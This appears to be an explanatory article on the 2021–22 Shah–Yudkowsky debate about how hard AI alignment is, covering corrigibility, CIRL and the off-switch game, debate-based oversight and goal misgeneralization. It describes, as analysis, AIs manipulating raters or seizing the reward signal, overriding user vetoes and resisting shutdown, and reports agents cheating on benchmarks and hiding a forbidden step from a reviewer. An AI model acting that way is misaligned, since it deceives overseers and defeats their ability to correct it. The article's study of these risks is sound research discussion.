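# The Shah–Yudkowsky debate on AI alignment difficulty in the MIRI Conversations

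## What were the MIRI Conversations, and where did Shah and Yudkowsky start from?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chatroom logs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI, opened several Discord channels so that its staff could argue with researchers from other groups, and then published the logs. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last in the series, came out on 28 February 2022. In it, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argue about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue what its makers or users want. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to kill everyone unless something he called a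 miracle happened. Shah took the danger seriously enough to make a career of working on it, but he had not found an argument that made it near-certain.

### The sequence and its dates

The conversations ran from 5 September 2021 until late November. In the first, Yudkowsky talked with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he thought alignment was extremely difficult, that some people seemed to disagree, and that with luck they could settle the matter that day.

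MIRI's index divides the series into three parts. In the first, Yudkowsky mainly debates Ngo about the difficulty of alignment. In the second, he mainly debates Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to advance steadily, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. The third part has a mix of participants and ends with the Shah log. Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, most of them researchers or forecasters from outside MIRI, joined some of the discussions. Besides chat logs, the series includes a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks a method of forecasting AGI from biology, and Karnofsky's written answer to it.

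MIRI wanted to publish the logs with little editing. According to the preface to the first log, a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences and added paragraph breaks, figures and links. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. They also moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow (extra timestamps show where) and sometimes merged logs from different channels. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting, according to Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

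The Shah log combines emails, chat and later comments, and does not print them all in the order they were written. Early on 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their September debate for his newsletter and asked them to check that he had not misrepresented them. Both replied within three hours. That afternoon Yudkowsky moved the discussion to Discord, where he and Shah talked until almost seven in the evening by the log's timestamps. They resumed on 7 November, with Soares and Ngo writing many of the messages, and again on 13 November, in a session that ended early on the 14th. Shah answered Yudkowsky's emailed objections only on 8 November, after two of the three chats, but the log prints those answers beside the sentences they concern, so someone reading from top to bottom reads them before the chats.

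Some follow-ups came later still, including an answer Yudkowsky wrote because he was unhappy that the series would otherwise end on a question he had not answered. MIRI announced in its 1 March 2022 newsletter that the series had finished the day before, and invited readers to a public question session that week.

### The two men, then and now

By 2021 Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, and MIRI's biography describes him as a founding researcher of the alignment field. Shortly before the series began, he said in a group discussion that the situation looked "incredibly grim". He thought that the field had made almost no progress, that he had no promising research ideas of his own, and that success would need a miracle, by which he meant a favourable event that his own model of the world did not predict. Five weeks after the Shah log appeared, he published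 a post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, as Kraus recalled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

Yudkowsky's view has not softened since. In September 2025 he and Soares, now MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A New York Times profile from the same month, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him. *The Problem* (2025), a MIRI statement by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods. Looking back on the book's first year, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand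 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

Shah began a computer science PhD at Berkeley in 2014 and joined the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in his fourth year. According to CHAI's page on him, he worked there on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what that person wants. By the time of the debate, he was at DeepMind and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research.

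Shah was already optimistic in August 2019, when he estimated in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that there was about a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against humanity, even if people concerned with the long-run future did nothing further. He called the number extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views, so it is of historical interest only, and his reasons are more informative. He expected AI to develop gradually and to fail in small ways before it could fail fatally, and he expected developers to fix the causes of those failures instead of patching over them. He said that one thing that could change his mind was a better understanding of where he and MIRI disagreed, which the MIRI Conversations gave him a chance to seek two years later.

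Shah now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome, but that several arguments make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. The good behaviour of current models does not reassure him much, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose reasoning people cannot follow, have hardly arisen yet. He accepts Yudkowsky's case as a reason to think misaligned goals are plausible, but does not see how Yudkowsky gets from there to extremely likely, which is nearly the same position he took in November 2021.

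### The vocabulary

The participants had been arguing with one another for years and seldom defined their terms. To see what alignment means, suppose users rate an AI's draft replies to their email. The AI is aligned if it comes to care about writing replies the user would really want, and misaligned if it comes to care about getting high ratings by any means. An aligned AI and a misaligned one may behave identically for a while.

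A pivotal act is Yudkowsky's term for an action, taken with an early AGI, that is large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. He guessed in his discussion with Ngo that, in the best case, only a few groups will have AGI for three months to two years. After that, too many groups will have it, and one of them will increase its power to a lethal level. The first groups therefore have to use that interval to change the situation permanently. His stock example is building self-replicating nanomachines and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not propose doing this, but uses the example to show how much power is required. He says the act he has in mind would be easier to align an AI to perform, but just as politically unacceptable.

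In this debate, "consequentialist reasoning" means planning by forecasting outcomes and searching for actions that lead to a chosen one. It has nothing to do with the ethical theory of consequentialism. A driver with a map and a destination reasons this way when a road closes and they find another route. A driver who has only memorised a list of turns is following what the participants call shallow heuristics, and gets stuck when the road closes.

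An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, even if they built it wrongly. It would stop halfway through a job if its operators told it to, even though finishing would serve its goal. Shah at first used the word more broadly, for systems that find out what their user wants, and he and Yudkowsky spent part of an evening on the misunderstanding.

The last term, out-of-distribution, describes situations unlike those a system was trained on. Humans evolved on the savannah, so spacewalks are out-of-distribution for them, but they can still do them. An AI trained only on email would face a comparable leap if it had to design nanomachines.

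### The argument as Shah summarised it

The draft that Shah emailed on 6 November reduced Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo to four steps. Yudkowsky asked him not to call it his "main argument", since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, and Shah changed that wording and some other phrases before he printed the summary in *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022). The steps themselves survived:

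1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. At that point either the world ends, or someone uses the AI for a pivotal act before a careless actor ends it.
2. Both outcomes take plans that change the whole world. The simplest way to produce such plans, and so the way developers will find first, is consequentialist reasoning. Long lists of shallow heuristics, which is how the summary describes the deep learning of the time, will probably not suffice.
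3. Developers select for systems that do impressive things, and this will eventually give them general consequentialist planners. But selecting for impressive results does not determine what the planner is trying to achieve. For most goals it helps to survive and to gain power, and an AI that pursued those means far enough would wipe people out. Catastrophe is therefore the default.
4. None of the remedies that people have suggested seems to prevent this.

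Ngo had offered several remedies. People might use systems not intelligent enough to destroy the world to do alignment research, or build a general AI that only states plans and never carries them out. They might also constrain how a system reasons, or give it the primary aim of producing plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research is almost certainly dangerous already, and that a plan nobody understands can kill everyone even if humans carry it out. He granted that constrained or deferential minds are possible, but argued that they are hard to build because the constraints tend to weaken the consequentialist reasoning that makes the system useful. He did not expect the first AGI to look like that.

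### What Shah accepted and what he did not

Shah accepted more of this than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. He was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will end up building systems that produce such plans. Ngo had accepted less. In an exchange that Bensinger pasted at the top of the log, Ngo doubts that Yudkowsky's notion of consequentialism is defined well enough to predict anything, and compares it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity. Shah did not dispute the notion, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky could begin later, at the third and fourth steps.

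Shah gave three reasons for being the more hopeful of the two. One is that partial safeguards, though they eventually fail, raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes dangerous. For example, an AI that states plans without executing them could cause extinction only through a plan so complicated that the people carrying it out do not notice where it leads. Producing such a plan takes more intelligence than acting directly. Shah's hope depends on an AI being able to perform a pivotal act at a lower level of intelligence than the level at which the safeguards fail, so that people can use it to end the danger in time. Yudkowsky denied that any such gap exists. He wrote that asking for a system weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world was asking for "nonwet water". Neither man tried to specify either level.

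Shah's next reason was that consequentialist reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it serves a bad goal. He thought there was a real chance that it would serve a goal good enough to avoid catastrophe, even without much effort at alignment. This contradicts the third step, and most of the November chats are about it. His last reason, given in a single line, was that he expected some coordination among developers not to do the riskiest things. Yudkowsky had predicted in September that governments would neither prepare for AI competently nor coordinate around it, but he and Shah mostly didn't discuss politics.

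All three claims are modest. Shah called the first two "non-trivially probable", and on 7 November he added that he did not consider most of the scenarios under discussion safe, only not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe. Yudkowsky therefore had to show that every way of avoiding disaster would fail, or almost certainly would, while Shah needed only one or two that might work.

At the end of his draft, Shah wrote that he wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent longer on whether a limited AI could do alignment research, which he considered a major crux of the disagreement. He traced it to different expectations about AI progress. Shah expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to consequentialist planning, in which case there may well be a period of years when AI is good enough to help but not yet good enough to kill. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break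 between shallow heuristics and consequentialist planning, which would leave little or no such period. Yudkowsky opened the chat that afternoon with this passage and asked what, concretely, a safely narrow AI that helps with alignment research could possibly look like.

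## Why did Yudkowsky expect powerful AI to have the wrong goals, and why was Shah not convinced?

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example because he thought optimists stayed abstract and so never noticed that they were imagining two different AIs. They pictured an AI handing over complete recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it was, but one giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it was. Shah replied that he had the same complaint about stories of doom, which always seemed to him vague about how the AI came to have a bad goal. He offered some examples anyway.

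### AI that helps with alignment research

All of Shah's examples deal with the opacity of neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell what the network is doing by reading them. Shah imagined an AI assistant that inspects the weights, runs some experiments and labels the neurons with phrases, pictures or paragraphs that people understand, so that people could trace the network's circuits much more easily. A more ambitious assistant would trace the circuits itself and rewrite the whole network as readable Python code. He also proposed having assistants search for inputs that would make a network do something people would rate as bad. Developers could train on those inputs, or hold them back to test other safety methods. Shah thought an AI could do all this without being a general planner, if it knew a great deal about how network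 activity corresponds to human concepts.

Yudkowsky answered that "AIs helping us with alignment" can mean three things, none of which would save the world. The AI might be smart enough to write a textbook from the future on how to build a safe superintelligence, but an AI that smart would kill you. It might help with literature reviews, which would be safe but wouldn't change the outcome. If reviews could save the world, he said, people should already be spending $50 million on them. Or the phrase might mean another trick for translating the numbers inside an AI into human language, and he put Shah's examples in this group. He said such tricks were "always the plan". He had his own list of them and estimated that about 5 percent of such ideas work. But he thought better transparency would only give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, with no way to make it stop.

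Shah accepted that his proposals were of this last sort, though he pointed out that training on the bad inputs does change the system. He concluded that they had not found the crux after all, since both expected people to build such tools but disagreed about how hard the remaining problem would be. Soares was less sure, and suspected that Shah did not yet understand which problems Yudkowsky thought the tools would not address. Either way, the proposals are insufficient only if alignment is about as hard as Yudkowsky believes, and he still had to argue for that.

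AI systems now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to fix ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the score and tried again. The study also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result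 is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

This poses a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that an AI whose help with alignment research makes a real difference is almost certainly dangerous already. He could reply that help of this kind makes no real difference. The experiment cannot refute that reply, because its agents could check their success against benchmarks, which much alignment work lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. The results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, and people could then build the next system wrongly confident that it is aligned.

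Models are also weaker at judging research when no benchmark exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human experts. One reader objected that the humans seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model very little room to think, so the 60 and 77 percent figures may not reflect considered opinions.

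### From safe tasks to lethal ones

Shah had asked for a story of doom that included how the AI was built and how its goal went wrong. Yudkowsky started from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, and asked Shah to suppose that something much like it became more capable as it was scaled up. Its developers train it on every video game, on predicting text and images, on computer puzzles and on simple tasks with robots and webcams. While they argue about whether to let it trade stocks, they keep making it more efficient, and one day it begins trying to manipulate people. When Shah asked what had caused that, Yudkowsky said that the games had pushed its planning over a threshold and that reading the internet had taught it about the people who write text. It realises that some of its tasks depend on people and plans around them, much as a player of Super Mario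 Brothers plans around the enemies on the screen.

Shah largely accepted this scenario, though he thought it would happen more slowly. He could see how it would end in catastrophe if the developers ignored the warning. Yudkowsky assumed that they would not ignore it. In his scenario, DeepMind understands the warning but knows only how to suppress the symptoms, while AGI gets easier for everyone else to build.

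Yudkowsky's first objection to training the AI to do what people say is right was that developers cannot train it on the task that matters. They cannot have an AGI build a billion nanosystems and mark the lethal ones as bad, because the first one from a superintelligent system would kill everyone who could mark it. Even if it did not, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, needs some good examples to reward, and people could not tell the good designs from the bad. Developers can therefore train only on what he called "weak-safe" tasks, on which the AI is too weak to do damage or to fool its raters. Shah's example was an assistant whose email replies users rate. The good behaviour it learns from those ratings would then have to carry over to building nanosystems.

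At first Yudkowsky stressed how far that is from the training distribution. Shah replied that this was not enough to predict failure, since nobody would conclude that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that some things generalise and restated his position, saying he expected the AI's ability to optimise to carry over and its corrigibility to fail.

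Soares gave the clearest reason for this asymmetry. He argued that the patterns of thought that bring success across many domains are implicit in every problem an AI faces, have a simple mathematical structure, and are constantly reinforced by training. The values people want the AI to have are not implicit in the problems, have no simple boundary, and are much further removed from the training. Yudkowsky added that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning. He repeated an example from the debate with Ngo, in which a planner that has to get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it will also want to stop people from filling the room with fog. In the same way, a planner with any goal will want to stop people from switching it off, because that would interfere with the goal. MIRI had tried for years to describe an AI that would let people shut it down without also wanting to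 make them do it, and had failed.

Shah thought that a lot of human values were implicit in internet text, and that training on human ratings was not very far from training on values either. If what people want is a natural enough concept, an AI might learn it from the weak-safe tasks alone. He did not predict this, and saw no particular reason to expect such training to go either right or wrong. He also doubted that an AGI had to be so single-minded that it could not be corrigible.

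*Consequentialism & corrigibility*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, sketches a less single-minded AI. The AI scores each plan on how many paperclips would result and on how well the plan fits the concept "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to disable its off switch scores badly on control, and so does a plan to rewrite itself into an AI that would disable the switch. Byrnes left open how the AI would learn the concept and what would happen in situations where the concept breaks down. One reader told him that MIRI had tried harder and more concretely than this, and that he should write the proposal in mathematics.

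Soares's argument explains well why competence should be robust, but it gives weaker support for the claim that values will be fragile. In later experiments, good behaviour sometimes carried over to new situations and sometimes did not. In 2022 Shah and several DeepMind colleagues collected cases of what they called goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. One simulated agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it just as competently and kept losing points. Four years later, Chen and colleagues found good behaviour carrying over. Methods tuned on three to five different benchmarks also improved the models' behaviour on a benchmark not used in the tuning, and in most open-ended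 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Tuning on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of the training seems to matter. But all of these tests used systems too weak to be dangerous. Nobody has tested the jump to dangerously powerful systems that Yudkowsky was talking about, and on his view nobody would survive a failed test.

### Training by debate

When the two men resumed on 13 November, Shah asked why people could not use AI to help them supervise AI, so that the supervisor is always smarter than the system under supervision. Yudkowsky wanted a version he could picture. Shah described debate:

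1. A human poses a question.
2. Two copies of the same neural network each give an answer at the same time.
3. The copies argue with each other.
4. A human judge decides which answer is better.
5. The winner gets a reward, and a learning algorithm updates the network.

Training would start with theorems and factual questions, move on to questions like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. The judge would evaluate the plan based on the arguments, without trying it first.

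Yudkowsky imagined the last stage. One AI tells the humans to email a certain DNA sequence to a laboratory and mix the proteins that come back, and each AI tells them that the other's plan is murderous. He asked what happens then. Shah answered that if the training had generalised perfectly, a large tree of arguments would support the right plan, and a human could follow each step. Yudkowsky said that he flatly disbelieved the whole scheme. His first objection was that an AI trained only on text would never be good enough at engineering for the question of its honesty to come up.

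Yudkowsky's reason was that humans did not learn engineering from text. Mammals practised spatial reasoning, early hominids chipped handaxes and children play with Lego, and these activities built the deep patterns of thought that people later express in their writing. He could not see how gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, would find those patterns through small improvements to a stack of transformers, the network design behind language models. He expected a descendant of MuZero, which he called Living Zero, to be ending the world while "GPT-5" was still failing at nanotechnology. Shah thought that text training would eventually reach the deep patterns, but agreed that the version he had described could not compete. He later said in MIRI's public question session that he had described a "stupidly inefficient version" because Yudkowsky wanted something concrete,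 and had meant it to show that such a thing could exist.

Yudkowsky's forecast on this point now looks wrong. The agents that Chen and colleagues used run on a language model, and they do what would ordinarily count as engineering reasoning. But he had said that small changes of architecture might make a system "no longer just a giant stack of transformers" even if its name was still GPT-5, in which case his forecast would not apply. Agents that search the web, run experiments and keep notes between sessions are quite different from a network trained only to write text people like. He also warned that a system changed in that way would be learning the more powerful and dangerous kind of work, and would go wrong as Living Zero does. The progress since 2021 counts against what he said about text, but it doesn't bear on this warning.

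Shah then asked what would fail next if GPT-5 found the deep patterns and its training generalised. Yudkowsky asked what the deep pattern was supposed to be. He argued that a person who explains the orbits of the planets thinks up hypotheses, sees where they fail, repairs them and invents calculus along the way, all in the service of a goal, so a network that does the same work must have something goal-directed inside it. He thought people called such a network safe only because they had not pictured what was inside. Shah accepted that the network would contain goal-directed machinery. He saw that, in Yudkowsky's view, his question had assumed away the entire problem, and Yudkowsky agreed emphatically.

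### The charge of circularity

By the end of that session, Shah could explain why he thought the argument was circular. He had granted that an AI able to carry out a pivotal act would have general skills, knowledge of the world and the ability to cause human extinction, but he wanted to know why it would use them for a bad goal. Whenever he asked, he felt that the answer described the skills and how an AI with a bad goal would use them to remove the humans in its way, which took the bad goal for granted.

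Shah could think of four arguments that powerful AI would have the wrong goals that were not circular. First, only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good. Second, human feedback is unlikely to express exactly the right goal, and small errors may be fatal. Third, even perfect feedback is compatible with many bad goals, since an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to pursue its own goal. Fourth, humans are the only known strategically aware intelligence, and they do not pursue what evolution selected for. Shah said that he understood these arguments without necessarily agreeing with them, and asked whether they were Yudkowsky's.

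Yudkowsky's answer, which he wrote after that evening's discussion, has two parts. The first is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection optimised humans only for passing on their genes, but it gave them other drives that happened to serve that end on the savannah. When humans became able to build Moon rockets, their abilities carried over to the new situation far better than their devotion to passing on genes did. Yudkowsky expected training to work the same way, giving an AI goals that lead to high scores under training conditions but no longer do so later.

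The second part assumes that training works perfectly. People rate events or stories as good or bad, and the AI learns exactly what produces the ratings. But people make errors when they rate. They weigh losses and gains inconsistently, for example, and can be fooled. If the AI tests whether fooling them raises its score, it will find that it does, and nothing in its data marks this as a mistake. An AI trained perfectly to seek high ratings would manipulate its raters, or seize control of the rating signal, as soon as it could.

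Chen and colleagues found a mild form of this in the agents they monitored, catching an agent cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. So systems of this kind do sometimes pursue the score at the expense of what the score is for. The monitors found no cheating in most runs, though they may have missed some.

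Yudkowsky's answer avoids circularity, since neither part assumes a bad goal. It is less clear that his answer shows failure to be almost certain rather than just possible. The evolution argument rests on a single case, and other analogies are available. Christiano has suggested animal breeding. He says that if people carefully bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, the resulting humans would probably stay friendly across the present range of human ability and perhaps well beyond it.

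The argument from ratings also leaves open the possibility that the AI learns what the raters were trying to express, even though their ratings are flawed. Yudkowsky wrote that he had proposed this himself around 2001 and had never found a reliable way to make it happen. That is a good reason not to count on it, but it doesn't show how often it would happen without a reliable method, which is what Shah was asking. Shah had also suggested that an AI trained on human writing would already have the relevant concepts, so training might simply connect its goal to them, and that raters with AI help would be harder to fool. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address either point in detail.

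After MIRI published the log, Byrnes drew the same distinction between saying that nobody knows how to make sure an AGI gets a good goal and saying that a careless process gives it a fatal one 99 percent of the time. He tentatively agreed with Shah that Yudkowsky had not justified the stronger claim in the discussion, though he thought it reasonable for some ways of building AGI.

But Byrnes was more pessimistic than Shah about debate. He argued that an AI that is really trying to win will think of hacking the judge, and one that isn't trying will be too weak to matter. He soon withdrew this as a false dichotomy. Bensinger pointed out that trying comes in degrees. Someone arguing about gun control may snap back without thinking, choose their words with some care, or in principle take over the world to win. As they try harder, they consider a wider range of strategies and search it better.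 Shah agreed, but did not see why an AI had to try as hard as possible to be useful. It might get much better at searching a limited range of plans without widening the range. Another reader objected that humans already try to a moderate degree and cannot carry out pivotal acts, so an AI that can must be searching harder. Shah granted this for a single human, but still thought better intuitions could account for much of the AI's advantage.

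Byrnes and Shah then gave rough estimates of the risk from plain debate, with no added safeguards such as tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning. Byrnes argued that training would reward some aspect of winning and attach no value, good or bad, to taking over the world, so the AI would do it if that brought more of whatever had been rewarded. He put the chance of a destructive goal above 50 percent and could imagine 80 or 90. Shah said that 50 percent for doom seemed plausible and that he was perhaps at 30, though that figure was "very unstable". He didn't think he and Byrnes disagreed much.

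## How did the written exchange handle misunderstanding and deadlock?

Shah and Yudkowsky spent much of their time in the chatroom working out what the other meant. They cleared up a confusion about corrigibility in roughly a day. They had less success with the question of why Yudkowsky was so pessimistic. Each roughly understood the other's view, but neither found anything helpful to say, and Shah dropped the subject.

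### Corrigibility and CIRL

Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning dates back to his September debate with Ngo, where he compared sound reasoning to a laser, whose photons all line up. Soares's notes on that debate describe a plan whose parts do not line up. It trades five oranges for two apples, then two apples for four oranges, so one part undoes the work of another. A plan without such waste behaves as if it followed one consistent set of preferences, and the participants came to call these "plans that lase". As Soares pointed out, the mathematics does not determine which goal such a plan serves, but an off switch gets in the way of almost any goal.

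The standard mathematical model of such a planner is expected utility maximization. The AI multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. MIRI used this model in its failed attempts to describe an AI that accepts being shut down, and Soares listed what went wrong. Some of the AIs would want to talk people into shutting them down, and some would bet at absurd odds that nobody would shut them down. Others would scan a person's brain over that person's protests and then ignore any further protest.

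When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the subject on the evening of 6 November, Shah said that this work seemed to impose corrigibility from outside on an AI that already had a goal. He asked why the goal itself could not be corrigible, and offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as evidence that it could. In CIRL, the AI's goal is to satisfy a human's values, but it does not know what they are and has to learn them from the human's behavior. Such an AI maximizes expected utility, yet it asks questions, is careful about irreversible actions and, at first, accepts corrections.

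Yudkowsky and Soares replied that CIRL doesn't protect anyone from a badly built AI. As an invented example, suppose an AI is considering an action worth either +10 or −10 to its user. The user knows which, and the AI gives +10 a 60 percent chance. If the AI acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the user veto the action, the user will block it when it is bad, for a value of 0, so the AI expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 and waits.

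Now suppose the AI has watched the user for a long time and has become 99 percent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The veto is now worth only 0.1, so the AI overrides the user if waiting loses more than that. It acts on its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If the true chance is still 60 percent and waiting loses 0.2, the AI gets 2 on average when it could have had 5.8 by waiting.

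This is a simplified version of the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where a robot can act directly, let a human switch it off, or switch itself off. The example assumes that the user never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for human irrationality, which makes matters worse for the user. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the AI is 60 percent sure the action is good, it still waits, expecting 5. If it is 99 percent sure, it expects 8.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting, so it overrides the user even when waiting carries no penalty. It would act even after the user objected, because it would still think the action about 92 percent likely to be good. In this example, the AI waits only if it believes the user errs less often than the AI itself does.

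Later theoretical work supports this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a human who see different parts of the situation, and finds that a fully informed AI never needs to defer. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the AI defers reliably only if its uncertainty about its goal is well calibrated and the human is rational enough, and an overconfident AI defers less.

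The part of CIRL most likely to be wrong is the rule the AI uses to infer values from behaviour. If that rule is bad, more observation makes the AI more confident in the wrong answer. Yudkowsky said an AI with a perfect rule would not need to be corrigible, because it could refuse to be switched off and still do what people want. Corrigibility is meant for cases where the builders have made a mistake. He added that he too would ask questions and act cautiously if he woke up in an alien world, even though he is not corrigible.

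Shah realized that he had been using "corrigibility" to mean something different. To him it meant that developers need to specify only how the AI should find out what outcomes they want, not the outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky, who had invented the concept and chosen its name, said that this was "absolutely not" what he had intended. At CHAI, Shah and his colleagues had treated MIRI's corrigibility and Paul Christiano's as separate concepts. Shah was worried that he had missed a distinction he used to know, and he went to bed because it was late where he was.

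### How they cleared it up

At 3:23 the next morning, by the log's clock, Shah posted a summary of the discussion, including the views he attributed to Yudkowsky, so that the others could correct it. He separated two reasons for wanting an AI to accept corrections: it might help people survive their own failures, or it might help the AI home in on what is good ("dialing in on goodness"). He granted that CIRL does not help with the first and claimed only that it does the second. He also listed five topics for further discussion, ranked by how useful he expected them to be. Each got at least a short answer over the following week.

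Ngo was unimpressed by Shah's remaining claim. He pointed out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could be described the same way, as sending out scouts to learn more about "winningness" and playing carefully until it knows. Shah agreed that any system that is uncertain about something it cares about will behave like this. He said he was claiming only that such behaviour is compatible with plans that "lase", not that he knew how to build a good CIRL agent.

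Soares was not yet sure that Shah had understood MIRI's concept, so he offered three statements as "checksums", after the short codes that computers use to check whether a message has arrived intact:

- A young, weak AI might accept corrections because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing what is good by its own judgement, or because it has some other goal and calculates that resisting would risk a shutdown.
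- CIRL is not corrigible, because a CIRL agent stops accepting corrections when it is old and strong.
- A corrigible AI would see itself as helping people with a fragile idea that nobody fully understands yet. It would let them operate on its mind even when its own model predicted that they were making a big mistake.

Shah said all three made sense to him. He found the third slippery, though clearly about the right sort of thing, and said he would be much more surprised if the first two turned out to be misguided.

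Soares also suspected that CIRL amounted to advice MIRI already followed, which was to have the AI work out what people really want instead of writing it down for the AI. He asked Shah to try an Ideological Turing Test (ITT), which means describing an opponent's view well enough that the opponent accepts the description. He wanted Shah to say which problems would remain for MIRI after people took that advice.

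Shah answered that the main problem was getting the AI to care about what people really want. Developers cannot train on that directly, because they have no way to compute it. Even if they could, the AI might adopt some other goal that matched it only in training. He added that nobody can read the networks, that developers are racing, that few people will understand the problem, and that there will be little time to study it. Soares called this "passable". He said it left out one point, that the AI will tend to kill you if you get it wrong on the first real try, but he doubted Shah had meant to be exhaustive.

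Soon afterwards Yudkowsky wrote that expected utility maximization does not rule out an AI that is unsure of its goal and learns about it from evidence, and that building one is hard for other reasons. Ngo said he thought they all agreed on this. The point was much smaller than the one Shah had set out to make, since he had given up CIRL as an example of corrigibility in MIRI's sense. But the exchange also corrected Shah's false belief that Yudkowsky considered value learning incompatible with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky's actual objection was that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right target, even if the target is a process of learning.

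Shah cleared up a second misunderstanding with an odd question. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a powerful plan is dangerous even if the AI does not carry it out. Shah asked whether this meant that a more intelligent Shah or Yudkowsky could not write a plan to help an alien civilization while remaining open to the aliens' corrections. Yudkowsky answered that he could, but would not want to unless someone bribed him, because he and the aliens would want different things. Shah then realised he had taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan good enough to build nanosystems is dangerous, whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky had meant that reading a plan does not protect you if a system with bad goals chose it.

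They still disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI the right goal, and about whether corrigibility must conflict with powerful planning. Theorists have since proposed ways around the conflict. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks the AI's aims in strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for corrigibility without uncertainty about preferences. This is evidence that combining corrigibility with powerful planning is not simply a mathematical impossibility, but it does not address what Soares called the hard part, aiming a powerful optimizer at anything its makers choose.

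### The argument about pessimism

On the afternoon of 7 November, Shah told the others that he was most confused by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were in their view. He usually agreed that each step of their arguments was a condition for guaranteeing safety, but not that people would almost certainly die if they failed to meet it. He offered an uncharitable explanation, which he said he did not believe, that they had a "Murphy bias" and assumed the worst would happen unless there was an ironclad argument for safety. He had tried to construct equally solid arguments for doom, but found a reply each time. For example, he argued that a superintelligence will know what human values are even though they are complicated, and that relying on good behaviour to carry over to new situations is a gamble that may pay off.

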